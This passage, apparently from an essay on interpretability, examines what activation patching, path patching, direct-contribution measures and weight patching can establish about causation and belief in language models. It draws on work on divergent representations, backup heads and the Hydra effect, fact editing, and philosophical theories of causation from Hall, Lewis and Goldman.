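The second hidden unit in the small network took a value that no input could give it. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) investigated how often interventions create states that a network would not enter by itself. Simple geometry suggests that this is common. Suppose the natural states for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. A patch that takes the first coordinate from one point and the second from the other produces (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues prove that exhaustive patching of coordinates produces states outside the natural set for almost any shape other than a box aligned with the axes.

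They then examined three methods used on language models: adding the average difference between two groups of states, replacing a state with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder (a separate network that rewrites a state as a sum of a few features), and a variant of distributed alignment search. For each method, they measured the least total movement needed to turn the set of altered states into the set of natural ones. For all three, this distance was greater than the baseline from comparing natural states with one another.

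Some of this divergence is harmless. It may lie in inert dimensions, or the later layers may respond only to whether a number is positive, so that its exact size doesn't matter. But Grant and colleagues also construct a harmful case. A network assigns an input to class A if any of three units is above 0, and otherwise to class B. The natural states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for B. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). One of the three units computes

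$$\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

This is 0 for all four natural states but 0.5 for the altered one, while the other two units stay at 0. The network now outputs A, as the researcher hoped, but only because of a unit that is inactive whenever the network recognises a real member of A. In an extended version of the example, the same altered state gives A in some contexts and an unrelated third class in others, so a researcher who tested only the first contexts would miss the problem.

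A test can show that the output depends on a state even if that state is unnatural. In every counterfactual, we suppose something that did not happen, and Lewis even allows a small miracle to bring it about. But an unnatural state is a problem for the further claim about content. To learn what the model would have answered if it had represented the Colosseum as being in Paris, we need to give it a state that it could have had while doing so. Hitchcock similarly considers only values that one takes seriously. Patching a component's whole state partly meets this requirement, because the replacement did occur on the source run. But it may never have occurred together with the surrounding states from the base run.

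As a remedy, Grant and colleagues change how researchers train the mapping in distributed alignment search. For each patch, the proposed algorithm determines which values its variables should have afterwards. They average the natural states that have those values and penalise the mapping for producing a patched state far from this average:

$$L = L_{\text{output}} + \varepsilon L_{\text{distance}}$$

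The first term rewards the predicted outputs, and ε sets the weight of the penalty. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, small values of ε reduced the divergence without reducing interchange intervention accuracy. For an artificial task with ten classes, a mapping was trained on the distance penalty alone, applied only to the dimensions that carry the algorithm's variables. Divergence along those dimensions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 0.99. Mappings trained this way also worked better on classes left out of training.

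The last result suggests that the penalty helps find directions the network uses, though the result comes from a very simple setting. The penalty reduces all divergence, harmless or not, and a patched state close to the natural states can still activate an idle unit. Grant and colleagues say they have no general method for telling which divergences are harmful.

### Effects that change with the rest of the network

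Even a natural state might matter only when certain other states are also present. Researchers often measure one attention head's effect and then reuse that number when describing a whole circuit. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) asked whether patching one place at a time could reveal that a head's effect changes when another head changes.

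In their leading example, head A feeds head B, and one number summarises the output of each. Patching A lets B recompute its output in response. Patching B leaves A as it was. These two kinds of patch cover only a small part of the possible combinations, so two different mechanisms can agree on all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both heads normally output 0 and that B, left to itself, copies A:

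| | a | b | Output if a + b | Output if a + b + a(b − a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A, B recomputes | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch A, hold B at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Patch both | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The extra term, a(b − a), is zero whenever A has its normal value or B copies A, so no single patch can detect it. But it changes how B affects the output. Under the first mechanism, raising b from 0 to 2 adds 2 to the output whatever the value of a. Under the second, it adds 2 when a is 0 and 4 when a is 1.

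The problem grows with the number of heads. If the output is a cubic polynomial in the heads' values and the connections between heads are linear, the polynomial has 10 coefficients for two heads, and single patches provide only 7 independent constraints on them. For five heads, there are 56 coefficients and 16 constraints.

Connections in real models are not exact straight lines, and Kadu and colleagues found that single patches could in principle detect every cubic term they considered, though the evidence was often weak. They examined 185 runs of GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, each involving a pair of attention layers. In 171 runs, patching both places at once would make the interaction suggested by the connection more than ten times as visible, in mean square. Researchers could therefore easily miss such an interaction, although this result doesn't show that the models contain one.

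To find out whether an effect really changes, one can run the two missing combinations. Let Y(u, v) be the logit difference with A's output set to u and B's to v, and let 0 stand for the normal output of either. The change in B's effect is

$$T = Y(u, v) - Y(u, 0) - Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)$$

which is 0 for the first mechanism in the table and 2 for the second. Kadu and colleagues measured it on the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, with an S-Inhibition head as A and a Name Mover head as B. In the median run, changing the S-Inhibition head altered the Name Mover's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size, averaged over the combinations they tried (as a root mean square). The largest change for any single combination was 17.4% in the median run. On 24 new prompts, the changes stayed within both of the size limits that they had registered in advance.

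This result gives limited support to that circuit. The S-Inhibition head's main role in the circuit is to alter what the Name Mover writes, but they did not test this because they fixed the Name Mover's output. They also tried to compare the result with heads that have no known role in the task, but most of the changes from those heads were too close to rounding error to measure. Their registered rule required a clear result on that comparison too, so they treat the whole finding as exploratory.

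### When the mapping does the work

All these problems can arise when a researcher has a definite state in mind. Claims about content also need a mapping that specifies what in the network corresponds to "Rome" or to "the first pair is equal". Distributed alignment search usually limits this mapping to rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) investigates what happens without that limit.

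They prove that one can then map any algorithm for a task onto any network that performs the task, given four further assumptions. It must be possible to list the inputs, as it is with texts, though the list may be infinite. Different inputs must produce different states at every layer. For each possible output, every layer must have at least one state that leads to it. The network must be large enough for the algorithm's variables to be assigned to separate parts of it in the right order. Roughly, the second assumption means that every layer retains a full record of the input, from which a sufficiently complicated mapping can extract any variable. The third means that there is always a state the mapping can use to produce the output the algorithm predicts.

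The result also matters in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible reversible networks as mappings in place of rotations. On the equality task from the previous section, rotations had found the algorithm's variables in the early layers but not in the last one. With the flexible mappings, this difference between layers disappeared. They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on a version of the indirect-object task. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. With the flexible mappings, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. With rotations, it came close to 100% only after the model had learned the task.

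In the untrained models, the mapping must have supplied the ability to pick the right name. The patches changed the output, so the output depended on the patched states. But saying that it depended on the network's representation of the order of the names would credit the network with something the researchers had trained into the mapping. Restricting mappings to rotations avoids this result, but it requires assuming that networks store information in a form that can be recovered by rotation. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

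Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep the permissive definition. If a researcher wants only to control one network on one fixed set of inputs, a complicated mapping meets every interventionist requirement. But they distinguish an implementation from a good explanation, which should help predict what a system will do in new situations. Suppose a child compares pairs of shapes and faces correctly. If we explain this by saying that the child judges each pair as same or different and then compares the judgements, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too. If the child fails with arrows, we were wrong about what the child had learned.

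A mapping unrelated to how a network works is unlikely to support such predictions, since nothing would make it assign the right values to unfamiliar inputs. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables located with linear mappings helped predict a model's behavior on variants of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira rather than Canadian dollars. Sutter and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the mapping from limited data, or that it will work on new inputs. For one algorithm on the equality task, even their flexible mappings stayed near 50%.

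This answer is convincing only if "new inputs" means inputs of a new kind. The 100% score on untrained models came from examples held out from the mapping's training, but those examples had the same form as the training data. Researchers who want to use generalisation as evidence have to change the form of the question as well as the names in it. They could also run the same search on an untrained copy of the model. If the search succeeds there too, its success on the trained model is no evidence about what the model has learned.

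### Conditions for a stronger conclusion

A successful patch therefore supports a claim about content only under assumptions that the patch doesn't test. In causal inference, identification assumptions are the conditions under which data support a causal claim. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who study models' internals should state these assumptions, as economists do. A paper should say whether it makes a causal claim, name the strategy that supports the claim, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were false.

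They name three assumptions for patching: that the components under study account for all the causal pathways, that the patch does not activate a dormant pathway, and that the measured quantity reflects the property of interest. Their coders found no section on such assumptions in any of the 30 papers reviewed, but they saw only titles, abstracts and basic details, which seldom show what sections a paper has. A smaller review of ten papers, which also covered the main texts, had the same result.

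Dependence does not require the assumption about all pathways, because an answer can depend on one state even if it also depends on many others. That assumption is needed for the claim that a circuit fully explains an answer. The other two assumptions bear on dependence, and the experiments above suggest how to check them in the Colosseum example.

The researcher should start from the run in which the model said "Rome" and check that the answer itself changes, not only its score. They should replace a component's whole state or, if replacing only a direction, choose one in the residual stream, where nothing can bypass it within that token position. Makelov and colleagues recommend this location, and they had a second line of evidence there. They calculated which direction would most change the Name Movers' attention, without training on the model's answers, and it closely resembled the one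 their search found. Patched states should be close to natural ones. If the researcher plans to rely on the measured effect when something else in the network changes, the two extra runs that Kadu and colleagues describe will show whether it still holds. If the claim relies on a trained mapping, the mapping should work on differently worded questions and fail on an untrained model.

A patch that meets all these conditions shows that the answer depends on something the two states represent differently on ordinary runs, but it may still be unclear what that is. The state at the landmark's name might hold the Colosseum's location, or it might only identify the landmark, with later layers supplying the location. Applying the same patch to a question about when the Colosseum was built can help distinguish these possibilities. If the model gives the Louvre's date, the patch has replaced more than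 a location, and the original result doesn't show that the answer "Rome" depends on a stored belief about where the Colosseum is.

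## Whether passing the test shows production

Even if a patch meets all these conditions and the answer "Rome" does depend on the state at the landmark's name, the state may not have produced the answer. The bombing also depended on Billy's shot, but the shot did not produce it. Conversely, a state may have produced the answer even if replacing it makes no difference, because a backup can produce the same answer once the state is replaced. To decide such cases, we need to know what could count as production inside a network.

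### Hall's definition needs a default

Hall tests for production by considering what would happen if only certain events occurred, which for his idealised neurons means that the others don't fire. An attention head has no equivalent inactive state, because it outputs a vector on every run. To apply Hall's test to a transformer, we have to choose a default output that counts as the head doing nothing.

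Zero is the obvious replacement for a head's output, but Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they tried it on the indirect-object task. They also considered zero arbitrary, because later components may rely on a head's average output as a fixed background, so they used each head's average over the corrupted prompts instead. This removes what varies between prompts, such as which name the head passes on, and keeps what is constant, such as the fact that it passes on a name. However, an average can be a state the network never enters. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) repeats an example from Neel Nanda in which the joint values of two neurons always lie on a circle, so their average is the centre.

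The choice of default can change which components count as producers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers "Rome" whenever the outputs of heads A and B sum to more than 3.5. On the Colosseum prompt A outputs 3, though its average over many prompts is 0, while B outputs 1 on every prompt. If the default is zero, neither head is sufficient alone, so {A, B} is the minimally sufficient set and both heads help produce the answer. If the default is the average, A is sufficient alone because B's default is already 1, so B does not count as a producer. Hall might prefer the first result, since he counts the oxygen in the air among the causes of a forest fire. Someone who wants to know why the model treats the Colosseum differently from the Louvre would prefer the second.

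A network also violates Hall's assumption that, under the laws of nature, if nothing happens at one moment, nothing happens later. Even with every head at its default, a model gives each token a probability, and one token ranks highest. If that token is "the", the empty set of events is sufficient for the answer "the". By Hall's definition, nothing then produces this answer, even on runs where several heads strongly promote it.

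### Looking for a conserved quantity

Under Salmon and Dowe's conserved quantity theory, researchers wouldn't have to choose a default, because causation depends only on what components exchange during the actual run. Mueller finds the theory appealing and suggests that researchers might apply it to older recurrent networks, which carry a state vector from one word to the next, by tracking what each component writes to the vector and erases from it. Mueller asks what the conserved quantity might be in transformers but doesn't propose one.

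None of the likely candidates for a conserved quantity shows which components produce the answer. When an attention head moves information about France from one token position to another, the residual stream at the first position loses nothing, so the information is copied, not conserved. The weights that a head assigns to different positions always add up to 1, as do the probabilities of the possible answers. But a fixed total only guarantees that one share falls when another rises, and we can't learn from it which component gave anything to which. The chips that run the model do conserve energy and electric charge, but they use energy on every head, whether or not it matters to the answer.

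Mueller concludes that counterfactual theories are still the most useful for this research. Many rival theories arose because counterfactuals are hard to test outside the laboratory, but a neural network makes such tests easy.

### Direct contribution

A more promising candidate is direct contribution, the term that each component adds to an answer's score. If $c_i$ is what component i writes at the last token position, its direct contribution to the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" is

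$$d_i = \frac{(w_{\text{Rome}} - w_{\text{Paris}}) \cdot c_i}{\sigma}$$

where the vectors $w$ come from the model's last matrix and $\sigma$ is the factor by which the model rescales the final stream on that run. Apart from any constant term, the contributions add up to the logit difference. Nobody has to alter the run to measure them, so no backup has a chance to respond.

A component's direct contribution is the closest thing in a transformer to one rock hitting the bottle while another misses. But it still involves a counterfactual. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows that it equals how much the score would fall if the component's output were zero and every other component, along with the scaling factor, kept its actual value. It is therefore dependence along a single route, with zero as the default, and it leaves out any effect the component has through later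 heads.

Later components may also cancel what a component has written. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the stream across about 100,000 tokens. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, adjacent layers averaged about −0.2, and some pairs were as low as −0.4. Layers further apart showed no such opposition on average. The pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger as training went on. When the researchers changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match.

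In these models, a layer can write information favouring "Rome" that the next layer partly removes. Crediting the first layer with its whole direct contribution would overstate its part in the answer. Patrawala and colleagues did not find this pattern in GPT-2, the source of much of the evidence on circuits.

### A head that produces an answer nobody would miss it for

A head's direct contribution to the output can differ greatly from the effect of removing the head. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that head H adds 3.0 to the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris". A later head, K, adds little when H has already promoted "Rome", but makes up for most of the lost 3.0 when H is removed.

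| | H | K | Everything else | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 3.0 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| H removed | 0 | 2.8 | −0.5 | 2.3 |
| H removed, K held at its normal output | 0 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 |

Removing H reduces the model's preference for "Rome" over "Paris" by only 0.4, and the answer is still "Rome". A researcher who looked only at this change would consider H unimportant, even though on the normal run H contributes 3.0 towards "Rome" and the other contributions together favour "Paris". This is the preemption circuit again, with K as the backup. H produces the answer, although the model would give the same answer without it.

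In the last row, K is held at its normal output, and removing H changes the answer. This reveals H's part, just as holding the backup at its actual value reveals the cause in Hitchcock's method. One could also remove H's output from the stream only after K has read it. Hall observes that this kind of step-by-step dependence usually remains even when there is a backup. In one of his examples, Suzy throws a rock at a window, but if she hadn't thrown, her hand would have dropped onto a switch and set off a catapult aimed at the same window. The breaking doesn't depend on her throw, but it does depend on the rock being in mid-flight, which depends on her throw. H's output in the stream, after K has read it, corresponds to the rock in mid-flight.

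### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small. To check whether they had missed any heads that copy the right name to the output, they removed all three Name Movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then measured again which heads affected the logits directly. Among those with no other known role, they called the eight strongest Backup Name Mover heads. Four of the eight resembled ordinary Name Movers even before the removal. Two heads that normally lower the right name's score also helped compensate. After the removal, one lowered it less and the other raised it.

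Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused this compensation. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which could make the network better at working with components missing. McGrath and colleagues then found similar compensation in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as a sentence to be completed with the sport Honus Wagner played. They calculated each layer's direct contribution to the model's preferred answer. Then they replaced the layer's output at the last token with its output on other prompts, and measured how far the answer's score fell.

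McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, removing a layer's output lowered the score by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though removal also deprives later layers of input. In one example, removing the output of attention layer 18 substantially increased the direct contribution of attention layer 20. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost score.

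Some of this compensation is not preemption. Some late feed-forward networks lower the score of the leading answer, and they lower it less when an attention layer stops promoting that answer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with a component that adds x to a score and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x even though no backup has taken over. In McGrath and colleagues' model, almost all the compensation for removing attention layer 23 (of 32) was of this kind.

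McGrath and colleagues also give two tiny models that separate the possibilities. In both, x normally equals the input u, and the output is

$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

In the first model, f is always −x, so y is always 0. In the second, f is 0 when x equals u, and u otherwise, so y is always u. Setting x to 0 doesn't change either model's output. Before that change, though, x supplied the whole output in the second model, while in the first f cancelled whatever x supplied. We can't tell which of these happened just from seeing that removing x has no effect.

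Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text, using up to a million tokens per model. They found that models of several sizes and families compensated for the loss of a head. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the right answer's score rose when they removed a head that had been promoting it.

Some of the compensation came from rescaling. The model divides the final stream by a factor that reflects its size, and removing a head often makes the stream smaller. Let S be the factor before the removal and S′ the factor after it. For a head in the last layer, with no later components to respond, the change in the score is

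$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d$$

where Δd is the change in the head's direct contribution. Suppose the original score is 10, S/S′ is 1.02 and the head had contributed 0.5. The score falls by 0.31 rather than 0.5, simply because the model has divided everything else by a smaller number. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they warn against taking the figure as precise. They had at first assumed that models repaired themselves on purpose, and came to think that some of the repair might be a side effect of putting a network into states it was never trained to handle.

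The backup heads are a better example of preemption. Rushing and Nanda found that these heads also copy names on other kinds of text. When given the stream that the Name Movers normally read, the backup heads began copying names on this task too. The same signal seems to activate both groups, but the Name Movers respond first because they come earlier, and they may cancel the signal.

McGrath and colleagues ask which component is responsible for the output, the one that acts in the intact network or those that compensate when it is removed. They suggest looking for an answer in Halpern's work on actual causation. As with the preemption circuit, the component that acted would be a cause under Halpern and Pearl's definition, but not under Beckers and Vennekens's if the backup fully replaced it.

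### Mueller on redundant causes and broken chains

Mueller argues that such cases are a general problem for research that takes counterfactual theories of causation for granted. The clearest example involves two neurons that act together, either of which would have been enough. Let their activations be $A_1$ and $A_2$, and let them feed a third neuron whose activation levels off:

$$B = \min(1,\; A_1 + A_2)$$

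If both neurons are 1, B is 1, and removing either one leaves B at 1. A researcher who tests one neuron at a time will conclude that neither matters. Holding the other neuron at its actual value worked for H and K, but it doesn't help here because that neuron wouldn't have changed anyway. Denoising one of them does reveal its effect, as in the OR circuit.

Mueller therefore recommends testing in both directions, as Heimersheim and Nanda do, and testing combinations of components. More varied inputs also help, because a neuron that responds to geographical terms and one that responds to political terms may be redundant on questions about countries but not on others.

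Backup heads, by contrast, are a case of preemption. Mueller says that simple removal would find the original cause but miss the backup until someone had removed the original. That is true of the backup, but simple removal finds the original only if the backup doesn't fully replace it, since otherwise removing the original would have no effect. Wang and colleagues found the Name Movers because their method kept other heads from responding.

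The other half of Mueller's argument is that C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A, as Hall's example of the hiker and the boulder shows. Mueller cites conditions from Halpern that are enough to rule this out: A can give B every value that B can take, and every route from A to C goes through B. In a network, a single neuron rarely controls another completely, and there are usually many routes around any one component. The whole residual stream is a bottleneck, and Mueller suggests that chains of dependence through it would hold, but a bottleneck isn't sufficient by itself. If A can change only a part of the stream that later layers don't use, the output depends on the stream and the stream depends on A, but the output doesn't depend on A.

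This matters for explaining how a model forms its intermediate states. Earlier research on Pythia 70M, a small language model, had found a feature that promotes the next item in a list, such as 4 after 1, 2 and 3. The circuit showed nothing leading to this feature, because the researchers had kept only components with a large enough effect on the final answer. Mueller instead measured effects on the feature's own activation, and found features that detect particular numbers. These feed features for sequences of numbers, which feed features for increasing sequences. The search also found features for citations, which probably reflected the test texts more than the way the model counts.

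Mueller replies to two objections. The first is that missing a few causes is acceptable. Mueller answers that models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, so researchers would keep missing the same kinds. The second is that these puzzles concern causes that are simply present or absent, whereas effects in a network come in degrees. Mueller answers that even if A strongly affects B and B strongly affects C, A may have only a tiny effect on C. Researchers also usually discard components whose effects are below some threshold, so they still end up treating effects as either present or absent.

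Mueller acknowledges that the argument has limits. At the time, nobody had shown that a large language model contains groups of components that are fully redundant in the way $A_1$ and $A_2$ are. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add together, so removing any one component makes a measurable difference.

### S-Inhibition heads as double preventers

The indirect-object circuit may also contain dependence without production. The answer depends heavily on the S-Inhibition heads' signal, which steers the Name Movers away from "John". When Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs so that the position signal pointed to the other name, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99. When they also reversed the name signal, it fell to −3.16, and the model favoured the wrong name almost as strongly as it had favoured the right one.

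We can describe this as double prevention. Let I stand for the inhibiting signal, R for the presence of "John" as a rival, J for the Name Movers' attending to "John", N for their having "Mary" available to copy, and M for the answer "Mary":

$$J = R \wedge \neg I, \qquad M = N \wedge \neg J$$

When I, R and N are all 1, J is 0 and M is 1. Setting I to 0 makes J 1 and M 0. The signal prevents something that would have prevented the right answer, which is the role Billy's shot played in the bombing. By Hall's test, {N} is the only minimally sufficient set, so the signal does not help produce the right answer. This fits the information the heads pass on, which is about "John" and where he was mentioned. The name "Mary" reaches the output through the Name Movers.

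But this reading depends on treating attention to "John" as an event that the signal prevents. Suppose that the two names are the only positions a Name Mover can attend to. It gives each a score, and converts the scores into weights with the softmax. If both scores are 2, each name gets a weight of 0.5. If the signal lowers the score for "John" to 0, the weight on "Mary" becomes

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^0} \approx 0.88$$

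Raising the score for "Mary" from 2 to 4 would have given the same weights. Since one weight is always 1 minus the other, we can describe the mechanism using the weight on "Mary" alone. The signal raises this weight, and the weight determines how much of "Mary" the head copies. Described this way, the signal looks like an ordinary contributor to the answer, and no prevention is involved.

Hall faced the same difficulty with his two-signal component, and concluded that production is relative to a level of description. The inhibiting signal helps to produce a Name Mover's output if we treat the Name Mover as a single unit, but it is a double preventer if we distinguish the scores inside. If Schaffer is right about triggers and muscles, the signal is a cause on either description.

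How much the answer depends on a head is a poor guide to whether that head supplies the name. The Name Movers write "Mary" into the final stream, yet removing all of them reduces the logit difference by 5%. Reversing the S-Inhibition heads' signal changes the answer, although those heads write nothing about "Mary".

### Following the route

Path patching comes closer to tracing production, because it tests one connection at a time. To measure how one head, the sender, affects a chosen receiver, such as the Name Movers' attention or the final stream, Wang and colleagues took four steps:

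1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the corrupted one, and store the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender set to its corrupted output and every other head frozen at its original output. The feed-forward networks recompute as usual.
3. Record the value that the receiver would now have.
4. Run the original prompt once more with only the receiver set to the recorded value, and read the logit difference.

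If the receiver is the final stream, no other head can compensate for the change. In the invented example, the method would measure H's effect as 3.0, provided that the feed-forward networks didn't react. Wang and colleagues left these networks unfrozen, so the kind of erasure McGrath and colleagues found could still reduce the measured effect.

Wang and colleagues assembled a route in this way from the early heads that detect the repeated name, through the S-Inhibition heads, to the Name Movers. They also patched the early heads' outputs to test what information part of the route carries. Changing the position signal had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-Inhibition heads, while changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8%.

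Such a route is evidence for production. If an answer depended on a head only through a backup or an unexpected detour, the tested connection would have no effect. But a connected route is weaker evidence in a network than in Hall's stories, where nothing travels from Billy's dogfight to Suzy's plane. In a transformer, a head that has stopped doing something still writes a vector that later components read, so double prevention leaves a connected route, as production does.

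A component can also produce an effect without any dependence along its route. In the example of the neuron that levels off, $A_1$ feeds B directly, but removing $A_1$ changes nothing, even with everything else frozen. Dependence also may not carry over from one step to the next, so finding it at each step doesn't guarantee that the start of a route helped to produce the end. A claim of production needs further evidence about what a component adds. For the Name Movers, this evidence comes from a separate check that they copy whatever name they attend to.

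A route through activations leaves out the weights that made the components behave as they did. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, test these by comparing a base model with a version of it trained to follow instructions. They keep the prompt fixed and copy the weights of a single head or neuron from the trained model into the base model. Then they check how far this restores an internal direction associated with following an instruction, such as writing only in capital letters. If F measures how closely the model's state matches that direction, the score is

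$$\frac{F(\text{patched}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{trained}) - F(\text{base})}$$

so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.

For comparison with copying weights, Sun and colleagues copied activations from the trained model into the base model. On the capital-letters task in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the two methods picked out largely different components. Copying activations pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights pointed mainly to neurons in early layers. Removing a few of those heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them alone recovered little. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the heads mostly gather and pass on a signal that the neurons help to create.

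An activation patch can identify a component that the answer depends on but that only passes on information from other components. Weight patching traces the answer one step further back, to the weights, but it still tests dependence, since it shows what the base model would do if some of its weights were different. It also requires two models with the same architecture, and the experiments covered only the six instructions for which the researchers could find a reliable internal direction. All six concern the form of an answer, so the results don't show which weights supply a fact such as the Colosseum's location.

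## The link from the fact to the internal state

Goldman's theory concerns the link from the fact to the internal state that serves as the belief. If researchers traced the answer "Paris" back to the weights responsible for it, they would cover only the later link, from that state to the answer. That evidence would help to show that the state is a belief, but not how it came about.

No patching test could show this, because an intervention, as Woodward defines it, overrides whatever else normally determines the variable. Let F be the fact, T the training text, W the trained weights, x the prompt, H the internal state and A the answer. If we ignore the random choices in training,

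$$T = t(F), \qquad W = w(T), \qquad H = h(W, x), \qquad A = a(W, H, x)$$

A patch replaces the equation for H with a value from another run and recalculates A. Neither F nor T appears in the equation for A, so the result would be the same however the weights had come about. Two models with identical weights pass and fail the same patching tests, even if one learned from accurate reports and the other got its weights from a random number generator by a fluke. The evidence for production has the same limit, because direct contributions and path patching also take the weights as given. Weight patching changes some of the weights, but it doesn't show where they came from.

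### An edited model that turns out to be right

Before editing facts in GPT-2 XL, Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for the internal states the model relies on to recall them (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022). They added random noise to the vectors for a sentence's subject, such as "The Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in downtown", and restored one internal state at a time. Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of the effect at that token came from feed-forward networks in the middle layers, which suggested that these networks store the facts.

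To test this, they changed the weights of one such network. They treated one of its matrices, U, as a memory that turns a key, which identifies the subject, into a value, which carries what the model has learned about it. To make the memory return a new value $v_*$ for the key $k_*$, they replaced U with

$$\hat{U} = U + \frac{(v_* - U k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat{U}$ by the key $k_*$ gives exactly the value $v_*$. The key is an average over short texts that end with the subject's name. The researchers use a computer search to find the value, a vector that makes the model complete the prompt with the answer they have chosen. The matrix C, which they estimated from Wikipedia text, keeps the disturbance to other memories small.

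In one example, Meng and colleagues edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model also gave directions from Berlin as if the tower were in Rome, and suggested Roman sights when asked what was nearby. The researchers call this kind of generalisation a hallmark of knowledge, along with specificity, which means that other facts stay the same. But the edited statement is false, and nobody can know something false. The two hallmarks distinguish a well-integrated belief from a sentence the model merely recites, whether or not the belief is true.

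Suppose that years later, for reasons unconnected with the edit, engineers take the tower apart and rebuild it in Rome. The model's answer is now true. Its state at "Tower" may also pass every patching test. Replacing that state with one from a prompt about the Brandenburg Gate would change the answer to "Berlin", and patching in the opposite direction would change the answer about the Gate to "Rome". The tests would have given the same results before the move, when the answer was false. The move did not cause the state or the answer, because "Rome" had been in the weights for years. The model is like Goldman's traveller who sees lava that someone else has scattered.

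Neither of Goldman's patterns fits this case. The move didn't cause the earlier edit, and by stipulation the two have no common cause. Suppose instead that the researchers had chosen Rome after reading a confidential plan to move the tower. The plan would then be a cause of both the state and the tower's new location, just as the man's intention was a cause of both his trip downtown and his friend's belief. The state and the fact would be connected in the way Goldman's Pattern 2 allows, though he might still object to how the model acquired its belief. The weights and the result of every patching test would be the same in both cases.

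A close look at the weights might reveal the edit, but that would be investigating the model's past. It wouldn't help in general, because ordinary training on the hoax about the town founded in 1847 also leaves a model with a true answer that the fact did not cause.

### Joining the tested link to the untested one

A researcher could accept all this and still argue in two steps that the model's answer depends on the tower's location. The location shaped the training text, which shaped the internal state, and the patch shows that the answer depends on that state. This would matter to anyone who hopes to learn from the model, because in Goldman's account of testimony the causal chain runs from the event through the witness's belief and statement to the listener.

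The first step needs its own evidence. Even with that evidence, the conclusion doesn't follow, because dependence isn't transitive. Suppose that the tower would have stood in Lyon if it had not stood in Paris, and that the prompt asks which country it is in:

| | Internal state | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tower in Paris | Paris | France |
| Tower in Lyon | Lyon | France |
| Tower in Paris, state patched from a landmark in Rome | Rome | Italy |

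The state depends on where the tower is, and the answer depends on the state. But the answer would have been "France" wherever the tower stood, so it doesn't depend on the tower being in Paris.

The argument fails here because its two steps use different contrasts, Paris with Lyon and then Paris with Rome. We could try to repair it by patching in the state that the model would have had if the tower had been in Lyon. Nobody can read that state off the existing model, though. With the tower in Lyon, the training text would have been different, and so would the weights. If we call the new weights W′, the answer would have been

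$$a\big(W', h(W', x), x\big)$$

whereas a patch gives $a(W, H', x)$, in which the later layers keep their actual weights. Even if H′ were exactly the right state, the two answers could differ, because the retrained model's later layers might respond to that state differently. Mueller's condition for joining dependences, that every route goes through the middle link, isn't met, since the weights affect the answer through the later layers as well as through the state.

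Lewis would accept the argument's form, because he counts a chain of dependences as causation. The tower's location in Paris would then count as a cause of the answer "France". But this gives no reason to think the model would have answered differently if the tower had been elsewhere, which is what the researcher wanted to establish.

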